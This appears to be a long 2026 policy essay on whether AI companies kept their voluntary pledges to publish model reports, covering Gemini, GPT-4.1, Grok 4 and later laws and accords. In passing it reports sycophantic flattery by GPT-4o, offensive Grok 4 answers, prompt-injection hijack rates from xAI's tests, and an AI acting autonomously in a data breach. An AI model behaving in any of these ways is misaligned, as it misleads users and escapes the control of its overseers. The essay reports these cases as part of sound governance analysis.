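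He also objected to making public launch the deadline. In his view, most of the risk comes from models that companies use internally, often well before the public sees them, so a report on launch day is already late. This may be right, but it supports a different pledge. Google promised to report on its public releases, and people can hold it to that while also asking for more.

After others pointed him to PauseAI's background document and to what Google had told TIME about the British institute, Stein-Perlman agreed that, on balance, Google had not fully complied with the Seoul commitments, but added that perhaps he just did not care much about them. The points that changed his mind were mostly about who had tested the model and when, so his concession does little to settle the argument about the date of the report.

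His critics relied partly on the ordinary meaning of a promise. People often expect a promise to be understood as meaning a little more than it says, so pointing to the literal words afterwards is a poor defence. If a company promises to tell the public what its model can do, most people will assume it means in time to be useful, and the obvious time is when they can start using the model. On this view, a company that means something else has to say so. Google could have said that it would publish within two months of launch, and then nobody would have been misled.

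This is a good argument, but ordinary usage is not so uniform. When people expect a promised document depends on what it is for. If a food company promised to publish the ingredients of all its new products, people would expect the lists by the time the products were in the shops. If a company promised to publish a report on each of its clinical trials, they would not expect the report on the day a trial ended. A transparency report is partly like an ingredients label, because people use it to decide whether and how to use the product, and partly like a research paper, because it sets out evidence for specialists to examine.

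Under commitment 6, the reports are meant to inform users. That purpose is therefore a better guide to timing than the word "publish". Anyone who used Gemini 2.5 Pro in its first three weeks did so without the information in its report.

A report at launch also lets outsiders check on the company. Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, saw two possible explanations for Google's late and incomplete card. Google might not have finished its safety tests before releasing its most powerful model, or it might have finished them and adopted a policy of withholding the results until the model was available to everyone. The first would be far more serious, and nobody outside Google could tell which was true. Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI* acknowledged the argument that the White House text does not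 require a card alongside the model, but still found the delay worrying because for weeks it had been unclear whether Google had tested the model at all.

### A month's grace

A company could also be allowed a fixed period after launch, such as a month, to publish its report. The main argument for this is that a launch-day deadline would make the tests worse, because safety teams would rush their evaluations and spend the last days before a release polishing a document instead of looking for problems. A related suggestion is that a company should test its most powerful model at least every four months, for example, instead of running a full round of tests for every release.

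Google's practice is close to that suggestion. It wrote in the May card that it tests for severe risks at regular intervals and whenever a model's abilities jump unusually far. It sets its alert thresholds low enough that, if one model stays below them, any model built before the next round of tests should stay below the danger level. Google wrote that its tests of Gemini 2.0 had given it confidence that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach that level. The forecast was correct, though Gemini 2.5 did reach the alert threshold for cybersecurity.

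The case against giving companies an extra month to report is that testing should be finished before the launch anyway, since commitment 6 asks for results on a model's fitness for deployment. If a reporting deadline would force the safety team to rush, the launch date is already doing so, and the company can postpone the launch. Writing the report may fairly need extra time, but other releases suggest that a month is generous. OpenAI released its o3 and o4-mini models on 16 April 2025, the same day that Google published its first Gemini card, and Kahn and Nolan reported the next day that OpenAI had published a safety report on them.

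A month is also a large part of the time that one of these models is in use. Google released the March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro 42 days before its successor, which came out on 6 May. It published the first model card about halfway through that period, and the results for severe risks eight days before the end. If a reporting rule let every company wait a month, people could mostly be reading about models they were about to stop using.

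Still, a one-month deadline would clearly improve on the current pledges, because outsiders could tell when a company had missed it. Deep Research's report would have met the deadline, at 23 days. Google's first card would have met it too, but the results for severe risks would have been a few days late. A stricter rule that still protects the safety team would require the main results and the risk rating at launch, and allow a month for the full report. OpenAI went some way towards this in February when it published its overall rating for Deep Research a day after launch.

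### What the wording supports

The wording of the pledges counts against Google's interpretation of "release". The White House signatories promised reports for significant "public releases", with no exception for experimental models, and hundreds of millions of people could use this one. The Seoul text uses "deploying" instead of "releases" and does not define it, but it would be odd to say that Google had not deployed a model it was offering to all its users. The parliamentarians were right that labelling the model "experimental" did not change this.

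Google has a much better case on timing, although it did not make that case in the statements that Fortune and TIME quoted. Neither commitment 6 nor the Seoul text requires a report by launch day, and Google did publish one. The critics' best evidence is the passage about publishing risk assessments in the July White House preamble. Neither Transformer nor Nolan and Kahn quoted that passage in their first articles about Gemini. The preamble is not one of the commitments, so it supports the claim that Google fell short of the White House's expectations but only weakly supports the claim that Google broke a commitment.

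Paragraph I of the Seoul text covers assessing risk, and a late report is weak evidence that a company skipped its tests. Google said that it had tested the model before release, and nobody has shown otherwise. It is less clear whether Google had finished its tests for severe risks on Gemini 2.5 by 25 March, because it said that it had relied on the same tests of Gemini 2.0. Paragraph I does not prescribe a method, so judging a new model by its predecessor's results could count as assessing the risk, but those results are weak evidence about a model that Google was advertising as a big step forward. Giving the British institute access after launch did not break the paragraph, because companies agreed only that they "should" consider outside evaluations "as appropriate".

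Google is most open to criticism under Paragraph VIII, because it requires so little. When Fortune asked whether the British institute had the model before release, Google declined to answer. It said only in August that the institute had not, when 60 parliamentarians were about to publish a letter about it. Paragraph VIII has no deadline either, and it could be read as covering a company's usual process and not each model, so PauseAI's "explicitly" is too strong. But Google knew the answer in April and could have given it without finishing a report or waiting for tests.

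## Missing and partial reports since 2024: which models count and how much must be said

Google published its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro late. OpenAI decided not to publish a system card for GPT-4.1, which it released about three weeks after Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro. Other developers have published cards that leave out test results or refer readers to an older model's card. For these missing and partial reports, the dates matter less than which models the pledges cover and how much a report has to contain.

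### How the White House signatories scored

In August 2025, Wang and colleagues published the fullest check on the White House signatories. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on what each had made public by 31 December 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had accepted the commitments only five months before the cut-off.

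On commitment 6 the average was 64%. Anthropic met all seven indicators and Apple met one. OpenAI met only five despite its overall lead, because the researchers gave it no credit for reporting its flagship model's limitations or appropriate uses. Across the 16 companies, the results were:

| What the company reported | Companies that met the indicator |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | 16 |
| Domains of inappropriate use | 15 |
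| Limitations | 12 |
| Domains of appropriate use | 12 |
| Societal risks | 7 |
| Safety evaluations | 5 |
| Results of adversarial testing | 5 |

All of the companies said what their models can do, which they have a commercial reason to do. Far fewer published safety results, and only Anthropic and OpenAI met both of the last two indicators. The counts are slightly lower because some of the others, such as Palantir, develop few models of their own. But the pattern is common well beyond the signatories. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. More than 90% covered the model's architecture and evaluation metrics, while safety information was often absent.

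The scoring was strict in some places and generous in others. Amazon got no point for adversarial testing because it described its red-teaming of the Nova models without giving the results. Adobe got its capabilities point for a press release about an image generator. Anthropic earned three of its seven points for Claude 3.5 from the older Claude 3 card, which covered limitations and appropriate and inappropriate uses. A company could therefore get full marks without putting everything about its current model in one document.

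None of the seven indicators measures when a report appeared, so a company that published three months after launch would score the same as one that published on launch day. They also don't measure whether every new release had a report, because Wang and colleagues looked only at each company's flagship model. Google's 86% for public reporting therefore doesn't show whether it reported on its smaller models. The study's cut-off date also came before the disputes of 2025.

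None of the commitments defines satisfactory conduct, so Wang and colleagues gave companies credit for meeting a minimum standard, even when a company's other actions appeared to conflict with the commitment. They came to doubt whether commitments this general mean much. Their worst examples come from commitment 7, which includes "protecting children". Commitment 6 is easier to check because it at least asks for public documents.

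They recommended more precise wording, commitments tailored to each kind of company, and a way for the public to verify what companies do. For example, each signatory could publish a report six months after accepting a pledge, explaining what it had done about each commitment. These reports would help, but they wouldn't reveal a missing model report unless the company also had to list everything it had released.

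### GPT-4.1, "not a frontier model"

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and two smaller versions on 14 April 2025, at first only to developers through its API. According to Kahn and Nolan, OpenAI said it would not publish a safety report because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did better on many tests. The company gave o3 and o4-mini as examples, and released both on 16 April. OpenAI reported in their system card that neither had reached "High" risk in any of the three categories it tracked.

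The figures in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* partly support the company's explanation. GPT-4.1 solved 48.1% of the problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, while o3-mini, which was already on sale, solved 87.3%. But GPT-4.1 did better on a test of fixing real software bugs, scoring 54.6% against 49.3% for o3-mini and 41.0% for o1, another reasoning model.

Whether the pledges covered GPT-4.1 depends on which models one compares it with:

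| Pledge and reading | Models for comparison | Is GPT-4.1 covered? |
|---|---|---|
| White House (July), fixed | The best of July 2023, such as GPT-4 | Yes |
| White House (July), moving | The best of April 2025 | No, because others were more powerful overall |
| Seoul, fixed | The best of May 2024, such as GPT-4o | Yes |
| Seoul, moving | The best of April 2025 | Probably not, though arguably yes for coding |

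The two fixed readings are easy to apply to GPT-4.1, because OpenAI wrote that it beat GPT-4o "across the board", and GPT-4o was a successor to GPT-4. On the fixed reading of the White House text, OpenAI could avoid publishing a report only by arguing that the release was not significant. That would be awkward, because its launch post, though marketing, ended by calling GPT-4.1 "a significant step forward in the practical application of AI".

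OpenAI's explanation makes sense only if the frontier moves as models improve. Even then, the Seoul text leaves some doubt, because its definition does not include the word "overall". OpenAI called GPT-4.1 "a leading model for coding", so a critic could say that it matched the frontier in coding. The more natural reading is that a frontier model has to be about as good as the best models all round. But the Seoul signatories did not promise a report on each model, so only the White House text matters here.

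The decision was also consistent with OpenAI's answer to the OECD the day after the launch, which tied system cards to frontier advances or new risks. OpenAI was therefore following a deliberate policy. But without a report, outsiders cannot check whether a model poses new risks. Kahn and Nolan noted that OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o had found some risks, though below the level at which it would have withheld the model. GPT-4.1 was more capable, and nobody outside the company could tell whether its risks had reached that level.

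Outside tests soon suggested that OpenAI had something to report about GPT-4.1. The security firm SplxAI ran more than 1,000 simulated cases and found GPT-4.1 three times as likely as GPT-4o to go off topic and allow deliberate misuse, CyberScoop reported. OpenAI had advised developers to give the new model more explicit instructions, but the problem persisted in SplxAI's tests when it followed this advice. This is one firm's result for a particular set-up, but a developer replacing GPT-4o with GPT-4.1 would have wanted to know about it.

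The contrast with GPT-4.5 is harder to justify. In February, OpenAI (2025) published a system card for GPT-4.5, then its largest model, even though it was releasing the model only as a "research preview". When it launched GPT-4.1, it announced that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from the API in three months because the new model offered similar or better performance on many tasks at a much lower price. Developers who switched to GPT-4.1 as a result were then using a model that had no system card.

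On 14 May OpenAI opened a Safety Evaluations Hub, a set of web pages with test results for several models, including GPT-4.1, according to Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content*. These results, which OpenAI called "a subset" of what it had, came a month after the model's launch and cover part of the first item on the White House list. In the same month OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT, as eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand* reported, so the model was no longer just for developers. OpenAI kept it in ChatGPT until 13 February 2026 and left it in the API after that.

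### Two short cards from April 2025

A company may publish a card and still leave out much of what the White House asked for. Critics of Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro complained mainly about two of the four requested items, safety evaluations and the results of adversarial testing. Google gave a safety comparison with an older model but no results for severe risks. Bankston complained that Google gave no details of adversarial testing, such as attempts to trick the model into producing instructions for a biological weapon.

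Google can't easily rely on the White House exception for dangerous capabilities, because it published its results for severe risks 12 days after the first model card. That card also did not mention Google's Frontier Safety Framework, so readers could not tell how close the model had come to the company's own danger levels.

Peter Wildeford, co-founder of the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, said that with so little information it was impossible to verify whether Google was keeping its public commitments (Dataconomy, 2025). Thomas Woodside, another critic, said Google had last published results of dangerous-capability tests in June 2024, for a model it had announced that February.

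Meta released Llama 4 in the same month, and Kahn and Nolan judged its model card about as long and detailed as Google's. Safety experts criticised it too. Wang and colleagues had found nothing adequate on societal risks or adversarial testing results in Meta's reporting on its flagship model of late 2024. Omissions are more serious for Llama than for Gemini because Meta can't withdraw a model that people have already downloaded.

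Neither company clearly broke commitment 6 by publishing a sparse model card, because the commitment says only that reports "should" contain the four items. A short card is not a fault in itself, since Mitchell and colleagues wanted model cards to be short.

Companies can also shorten their reports by changing what they test for. In the week it launched GPT-4.1, OpenAI revised its safety framework and dropped persuasion (a model's ability to talk people into harmful actions or false beliefs) from the risks it would assess before each release. Later system cards could leave out persuasion and still report every test OpenAI had run. Kahn and Nolan found experts divided over the revision as a whole, with some praising its clarity and others alarmed.

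### One report for a whole family

When Google published its first Gemini 2.5 Pro model card, a spokesperson told Kahn and Nolan that a more complete safety report would come "once per model family". A family is a group of related models that share a name, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and the smaller, cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash. Google could still publish a short card for each model, but a single full report would leave out anything Google learned about models released after it.

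Bankston was most worried about fine-tuned versions, which a developer makes by training an existing model further for a narrower purpose, such as coding or cybersecurity. These can behave very differently from the original model. If Google tested the original and then released a version trained for cybersecurity, the model family's report would describe the original, even though the cybersecurity version is more worrying.

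Even an ordinary update can change a model's behaviour. Transformer cited an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's tests missed the problem, and a report written for the original GPT-4o could not have covered it.

The White House text refers to "all new significant model public releases", which is hard to reconcile with publishing one report per model family. Google would have to argue that the short cards are enough, or that later models in a family are not significant or not within scope. The second argument is plausible for a small model if the threshold in the scope clause moves over time, but much weaker if the threshold is fixed.

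Google's reporting improved from Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 3. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) came out in November 2025, while Google was still calling the model a preview. This separate report on severe risks covers weapons, cyberattacks, AI research and harmful manipulation. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz was still disappointed by how little Google said about outside testing, and saw no reason to withhold the testers' names.

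Google then relied on this report for a smaller model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* says that Gemini 3 Pro had stayed below Google's danger levels and that Flash was "less capable". This shortcut is reasonable because if the strongest model in a series can't do something dangerous, a weaker one built in much the same way probably can't either.

The shortcut became less convincing in 2026 as the Flash models improved. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (May 2026) and *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (July 2026) both base their conclusions about severe risks mainly on tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which has its own card from February. When it published each card, Google called 3.1 Pro its "most generally capable model". But by Google's figures, Gemini 3.6 Flash beat 3.1 Pro on every performance test in the July card, including a set of long software tasks where it scored 49%, compared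 with 12% for 3.1 Pro.

Google would reply that what matters is performance in the areas its safety framework covers, not general ability. It wrote that 3.6 Flash showed no "material increases in performance" in those areas. It also ran extra tests for cyberattacks, where earlier models in the series had reached the alert threshold, and the new model stayed below the danger level. But the framework also covers AI research, and Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 63.9% on a test of machine-learning engineering, compared with 42.6% for 3.1 Pro. That may still be far from dangerous, but Google gave no results in the card that would let a reader judge.

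The cards are also short because they refer to one another. The Gemini 3.6 Flash card refers readers to the 3.5 Flash card for acceptable uses, and that card refers them to the 3 Flash card. This is a smaller failing than leaving the information out, but readers have to assemble a new model's report from several documents.

Readers can't work out the safety scores by following the links. Google reported that 3.6 Flash broke Google's content rules in text conversations 1.35 percentage points less often than 3.5 Flash, and that 3.5 Flash broke them 3.9 points less often than 3 Flash, but it did not say how often any of the three broke them. Readers also can't add the two improvements together, because Google changed its tests and warned that results from different cards are not directly comparable.

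On the moving reading, Google did not owe a report on 3.6 Flash, because the model's card shows rival models from OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic ahead on several coding tests. On the fixed reading, the model was well within scope and the card should have contained more. The Decoder reported in mid-2026 that Gemini 3.5 Pro was months behind schedule and not yet available, so the lack of a report on it did not breach any pledge.

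### Grok 4

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, launched Grok 4 late on 9 July 2025. The livestream promoted its high test scores, according to Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025). Eight days later there was still no system card, as Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, reported, and xAI did not answer when asked if one existed. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to the company, said it had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities but gave no details of the results. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at its competitor Anthropic, called the lack of reporting "reckless".

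xAI had accepted only the Seoul commitments, so it had never promised a report for each significant release. But it could not argue, as OpenAI did about GPT-4.1, that Grok 4 was not a frontier model. xAI later wrote that its models "push the frontier of AI capabilities", which puts Grok 4 within the Seoul definition of frontier AI on any reading.

The strongest case against xAI was based on its whole record. According to Nolan, it had released earlier versions of Grok without disclosing safety tests either. In Seoul, the company had affirmed that it would publicly report its models' capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses. Fourteen months later, it could point to plenty of test scores on capabilities but apparently very little on limitations or appropriate uses.

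The earliest date on a card for Grok 4 is 20 August, 42 days after launch. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) gives that as the date it was "last updated", so a first version may have appeared sooner. The card is short but has more safety results than Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The most important results concern biology. On a test of solving problems in virology experiments, the version of Grok 4 on xAI's website scored 71%, compared with about 22% for human experts, a result that biosecurity specialists would have wanted at launch in July. xAI called biology its area of highest concern and described filters that block detailed help with biological weapons.

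A late card can also omit how a model behaved at release. For the August results on Grok 4, xAI tested the versions "now available" to customers, with the safety instructions it was using by then. It had already changed the model's instructions in July, after Grok 4 searched the web for Musk's opinions before giving its own and, when users asked for its surname, found a meme and answered "MechaHitler". The results therefore don't cover the model's first days, when outsiders relied on users' posts to learn how it behaved.

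The Grok 4 card also does not describe the model's intended uses, which the Seoul preamble mentions. xAI added a description in its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (7 April 2026), which presents the model as a general-purpose assistant that people should not use for high-risk decisions in medicine, law or finance without expert oversight.

By then xAI was publishing cards more regularly. Its *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) appeared in September, and xAI (2025) published one for Grok 4.1 in November. But the company did not always publish on time. In the April 2026 card, it noted that Grok 4.20 was already available to the public in its apps but did not say when it had become available.

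That card also shows how a report can include a result and still hide its significance. One of xAI's tests measures how often instructions planted in material the model reads can hijack it. The attacks worked 33% of the time on Grok 4.20, compared with 2% for Grok 4, according to the card from the previous August. The rate at which the model went along with harmful multi-step tasks also rose, from 14% to 30%. xAI compared Grok 4.20 with Grok 4 on honesty, flattery and knowledge of biology, but not on these two tests, so anyone who read only the new card would not know that the rates had risen. The model may not have become that much worse, because xAI ran the 2025 tests with safety instructions in place and the set-ups may have differed.

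xAI wrote that the "primary purpose" of its card for Grok 4.5, released in 2026, was to detail the model's strengths and limitations. With the next model, xAI did something more useful by publishing results before they were final and correcting them within a week. Its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) is dated 12 August and was revised five days later, with a list of changes at the front that includes corrections to four sets of results. Companies usually excuse a late report by saying that the results aren't final.

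### Fuller reports

OpenAI has published some of the most detailed reports since the GPT-4.1 dispute. In its system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, a reasoning model from March 2026, OpenAI estimated from the pattern of real conversations that 99.9534% of the model's answers would comply with its harassment policy, even without its other safeguards. That is about one violation in every 2,100 answers. Google's Flash cards give only the change from one model to the next, so readers can't calculate a violation rate for Gemini.

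OpenAI also seems to have moved away from the idea that only frontier models need a system card. *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), dated 4 May, covers a model built for quick answers rather than OpenAI's most capable one. It includes tests of disallowed content, attempts to get round the safeguards, and conversations with simulated users in mental distress. In April 2025, OpenAI thought a model of roughly that standing didn't need a system card.

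Model cards for the most capable models have become very long. Free Systems, a project that turns model cards into trading cards, has collected 28 model cards from nine developers, mostly from 2026, and puts the one for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 28,000 words. Google's card for Gemini 3.5 Flash is seven pages long, and several of its sections only link to another card. Both cards count as reports under the wording of commitment 6.

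## Whether the pledges still apply after the laws of 2025 and 2026

In the paragraph above the July scope clause, the White House wrote that companies intend the commitments to "remain in effect until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". Anyone who uses the commitments to judge a report from 2025 or 2026 is therefore assuming that they are still in force.

Two laws might now meet that condition. The European Union's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and California's SB 53, a law on the largest AI models, took effect on 1 January 2026. If either triggers the expiry clause, a company could say that it no longer has to publish reports under commitment 6, regardless of what the law requires.

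### What would end the White House commitments

The word "intend" weakens the clause. A company that dropped the commitments early could say that it had planned to keep them but changed its mind. But the White House gave no other end point, and the text has no notice period or exception for a change of president. Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's main executive order on AI in January 2025, but he could not revoke the companies' own promises.

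"Regulations" is also ambiguous, but it makes more sense to read it as binding rules of any kind. American lawyers often use the word for rules that an agency writes under a statute, which would exclude SB 53 because it is itself a statute. The sentence before the expiry clause mentions "existing laws and regulations", which suggests that the two are different. But on that narrow reading, if Congress passed a detailed law on model reports, the commitments would continue until an agency wrote rules under it.

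The clause doesn't say whose regulations count. The White House seems to have had federal law in mind, because in the July preamble it promised to pursue "bipartisan legislation" at home and mentioned other countries only in connection with an international code of conduct. If only federal law counts, the commitments are still in force. Duball reported in September 2026 that Congress was at an impasse and that Trump still opposed federal legislation (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

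There is a practical case for counting foreign and state laws, because a law's contents probably matter more than which government passed it. Developers sell the same models in Paris, Sacramento and Houston, and users in all three cities can read a report on a public website. If California required every developer to publish everything in commitment 6, it would be pedantic to insist that the pledge still applied because Congress had not acted.

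It is also unclear whether the eight commitments expire together. The White House wrote about "these voluntary commitments" as a group, and they include watermarks for AI-generated images and rewards for outsiders who find flaws. If they expire only as a group, a law on model reports alone can't end them. The reading most generous to the companies is that each commitment expires when a law covers its subject.

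### Whether the two laws cover the same issues

Even on that generous reading, the EU AI Act is a poor match for commitment 6, because most of the information it requires doesn't go to the public. Developers have to write technical documentation and give it to regulators on request. They also have to give companies that build on a model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations. For the most powerful models, developers must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which include risks to fundamental rights, so the Act does touch on discrimination.

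The main thing every such developer must publish is a summary of its training data, which commitment 6 doesn't ask for. The EU also has a code of practice that developers can sign to show they comply with the Act. Its signatories agree to publish summaries of their safety reports on the most powerful models, but only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. Users, whom commitment 6 is meant to inform, could therefore learn very little about a model even if a regulator in Brussels learned a lot.

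SB 53 is much closer to the pledges. It even uses the term "transparency report", and it sets a deadline, which all three pledges lack. A developer must publish the report on its website "before, or concurrently with, deploying a new frontier model" or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Because the deadline is tied to deployment, nobody has to know the launch date in advance.

The California legislature also defined "deploy" as making a model available to others to use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A company could still argue that a public preview is mainly for evaluation, but this would be difficult if it had opened the preview to hundreds of millions of people, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

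The law's publication requirements are narrower than commitment 6. Every frontier developer has to publish basic facts about the model, such as its release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions on use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million also have to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risks, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A catastrophic risk is roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A company could comply without telling users that its model makes up facts or treats some groups worse than others.

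| | Commitment 6 | EU AI Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main readers | The public | Regulators and companies that build on the model | The public |
| Deadline for a public report on the model | None | None in the Act | At or before deployment |
| Capabilities and limitations | Yes | Yes, for those readers | Basic facts only |
| Tests for severe risks | Yes, unless publishing them would be irresponsible | Yes, for the most powerful models, but not for the public | Summaries, from large developers |
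| Bias and other societal risks | Yes | Partly | No |

The laws also cover a different set of models than the pledges do. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, while the White House pledges compared models by how powerful they were overall. A model trained with less computation is outside SB 53, however capable or popular it is.

"Substantially the same" allows some differences. A large developer could reasonably argue that SB 53 has replaced the part of commitment 6 about dangerous capabilities, at least for its biggest models, and the public would lose little because the law is stricter. That argument doesn't work for bias and everyday limitations. The White House included both in the heading of commitment 6 and again in the list of what a report should include, so they are hard to treat as minor details. On the most natural reading, commitment 6 is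 still in force.

### The G7 code and the Seoul text

The G7 called on organisations to follow the code "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches". This implies that the code is temporary, but the G7 set no end date and gave no test for when governments have finished. The EU has a detailed law but the United States has no federal equivalent, so governments are arguably still developing their approaches.

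The G7 countries and the companies have kept using the code. The OECD published a new round of submissions in October 2026, more than a year after the EU's rules for general-purpose models began to apply.

The Seoul text has no expiry clause, so a new law can't end those commitments automatically, even if it covers everything in them. A company that wanted to stop following them would have to withdraw, and the text has no procedure for that. The Seoul commitments therefore continue alongside any legal duties for xAI and Mistral, which never accepted the White House commitments.

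### What the signatories have said

In January 2025, the month Trump returned to office, several signatories told the Brennan Center how they were meeting the White House commitments, and some described future plans. They evidently expected the commitments to outlast the administration that had negotiated them.

In March 2025, TechCrunch reported that Anthropic had removed its material on the White House commitments from its website. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, had noticed the change. Anthropic replied that it remained committed to the pledges and would add a section to its site showing how its work matched them. That is the clearest statement from any signatory since the change of president. But Anthropic made it before either law applied, so it doesn't show whether the company thinks the expiry clause has since taken effect.

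Google told the press on 29 August 2025 that it was fulfilling its Seoul commitments. The EU's rules had by then applied for 27 days, so Google did not treat them as a replacement for those commitments. Google did not name the White House commitments in the statement that Nolan reported. No signatory seems to have announced that a law has ended its White House commitments.

No signatory seems to have published a timetable saying how many days or weeks after launch it will release its model reports. Anthropic's 2023 promise to include model cards in all future model releases is still the closest thing to one.

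Google publishes model cards for far more models than it promised to. Google DeepMind's model card page had 53 entries in November 2026, about half of them dated that year. They include music generators, robotics models and small models that anyone can download, and many of them fall outside the July scope clause on any reading. Google doesn't state on the page which models get a card or how soon after release.

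### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new term for AI. All of these companies except xAI had accepted the 2023 commitments. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, explains, the accord describes four layers of controls that companies should set up:

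- Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment.
- An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator that also assesses them.
- An independent committee of the board that oversees the other three and receives their reports.

None of these is a public report on a model. The reports in the fourth layer go to the company's own board. If an auditor found a serious weakness, users would hear of it only if the company decided to tell them.

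The wording is also weaker than in 2023. The signatories used "will" only when they agreed to meet regularly about safety standards. They wrote that "we believe each company should implement" the four layers. Connor Martin, a former Treasury official who worked on binding agreements with companies, argued in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* that nobody can show that a company has broken a promise worded like that. He also found the accord less detailed than the 2023 commitments.

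The accord can't trigger the expiry clause, because it is another voluntary promise. The signatories wrote that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations, but Mascellino notes that the accord itself creates no new regulatory requirements. The accord also has almost nothing to do with the subject of commitment 6.

The companies added dates when they met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists five deadlines, three for the end of the year and two for the end of January:

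- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and to "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review whether it is complying.

The controls are partly meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Companies must hire an auditor by December 31, but Stan points out that the auditor has no deadline for finishing any work. None of the five deadlines applies to a report on a model because, as in Seoul, the companies accepted dates only for things they do once.

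### The Paris Declaration of November 2026

Six weeks after the accord, another group of companies did make a new promise about disclosure. In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), developers of frontier models commit to "disclose model capabilities, limitations, and known risks". Nine governments and nine companies, including Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, signed it on 9 November.

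This is close to the heading of commitment 6. The developers added "known risks" but left out appropriate uses and any explicit mention of bias. They also left out the word "publicly", so a company could argue that telling a regulator or its customers is enough. They did not say which releases require disclosure or when it is due.

A separate passage is more clearly about the public. The signatories agree to publish the "non-sensitive findings of our evaluations" in a standard format and to create a shared public repository. That could make reports much easier to compare. But governments signed alongside the companies and also test models, so it isn't clear whose evaluations "our" refers to. The signatories set no date for the repository and did not say who decides what is sensitive.

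The declaration says the Hiroshima process and the Seoul commitments laid the groundwork for cooperation, which suggests that its signatories don't consider either obsolete. It does not mention the White House commitments.

Google, Meta, Amazon and xAI are not among the signatories, which makes the expiry clause more important for Google, Meta and Amazon. OpenAI and Anthropic have now renewed their promise to disclose what their models can and can't do, though only in general terms. The 2026 accord, which Google and Meta signed, has no such promise, so the White House text of July 2023 is still the fullest disclosure promise those two companies have made.

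### Whether a broken pledge is deceptive

None of the pledges has its own penalty, but in July 2023 the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine pointed out that companies that broke them might still face one under American law. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, enforces it. The FTC had previously found that breaking certain public promises could violate Section 5, and had warned that it would watch what generative AI companies said in public. A company that accepted the White House commitments and then ignored them might therefore have deceived its customers.

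In general, the FTC has to show that a company's statement was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to their decisions. That would be difficult if a company had only published a model report late. The company could reply that commitment 6 has no deadline, that the release was not "significant", or that the expiry clause had already ended the commitment. It could also argue that hardly anyone chooses a chatbot because of a promise to publish test results. That argument is weaker for business customers, some of whom read safety reports before they buy.

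A legal case would be easier to make against a company that had clearly described its current practice, as Anthropic did in its answer to the OECD, and then quietly stopped following it. The company that describes its practices most clearly therefore faces the greatest legal risk, which gives every other company a reason to stay vague.

Nobody seems to have brought a deception case over a late, incomplete or missing model report. Consumers can't sue under Section 5 themselves, although many states have similar laws that let them. Duball reports that OpenAI, one of the signatories, faces a class action under a computer fraud law over a breach at Hugging Face in which the company's AI acted autonomously. The plaintiffs are suing over harm they say OpenAI caused, which is usually easier to explain to a court than a missing document.

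The FTC may also have little interest in such a case, though the evidence for this is weak. When Trump listed the agencies that would deal with harmful uses of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but not the FTC, which Duball thought notable. However, Trump was talking about people who misuse models, not developers who break their promises.

SB 53 has made the deception argument less necessary for severe risks. If a large developer fails to publish a report that the law requires, California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation without showing that anyone was misled. Consumer protection law is still the most obvious way to enforce the promise in an American court when a report leaves out bias or everyday errors, or when a model is too small for SB 53 to cover.
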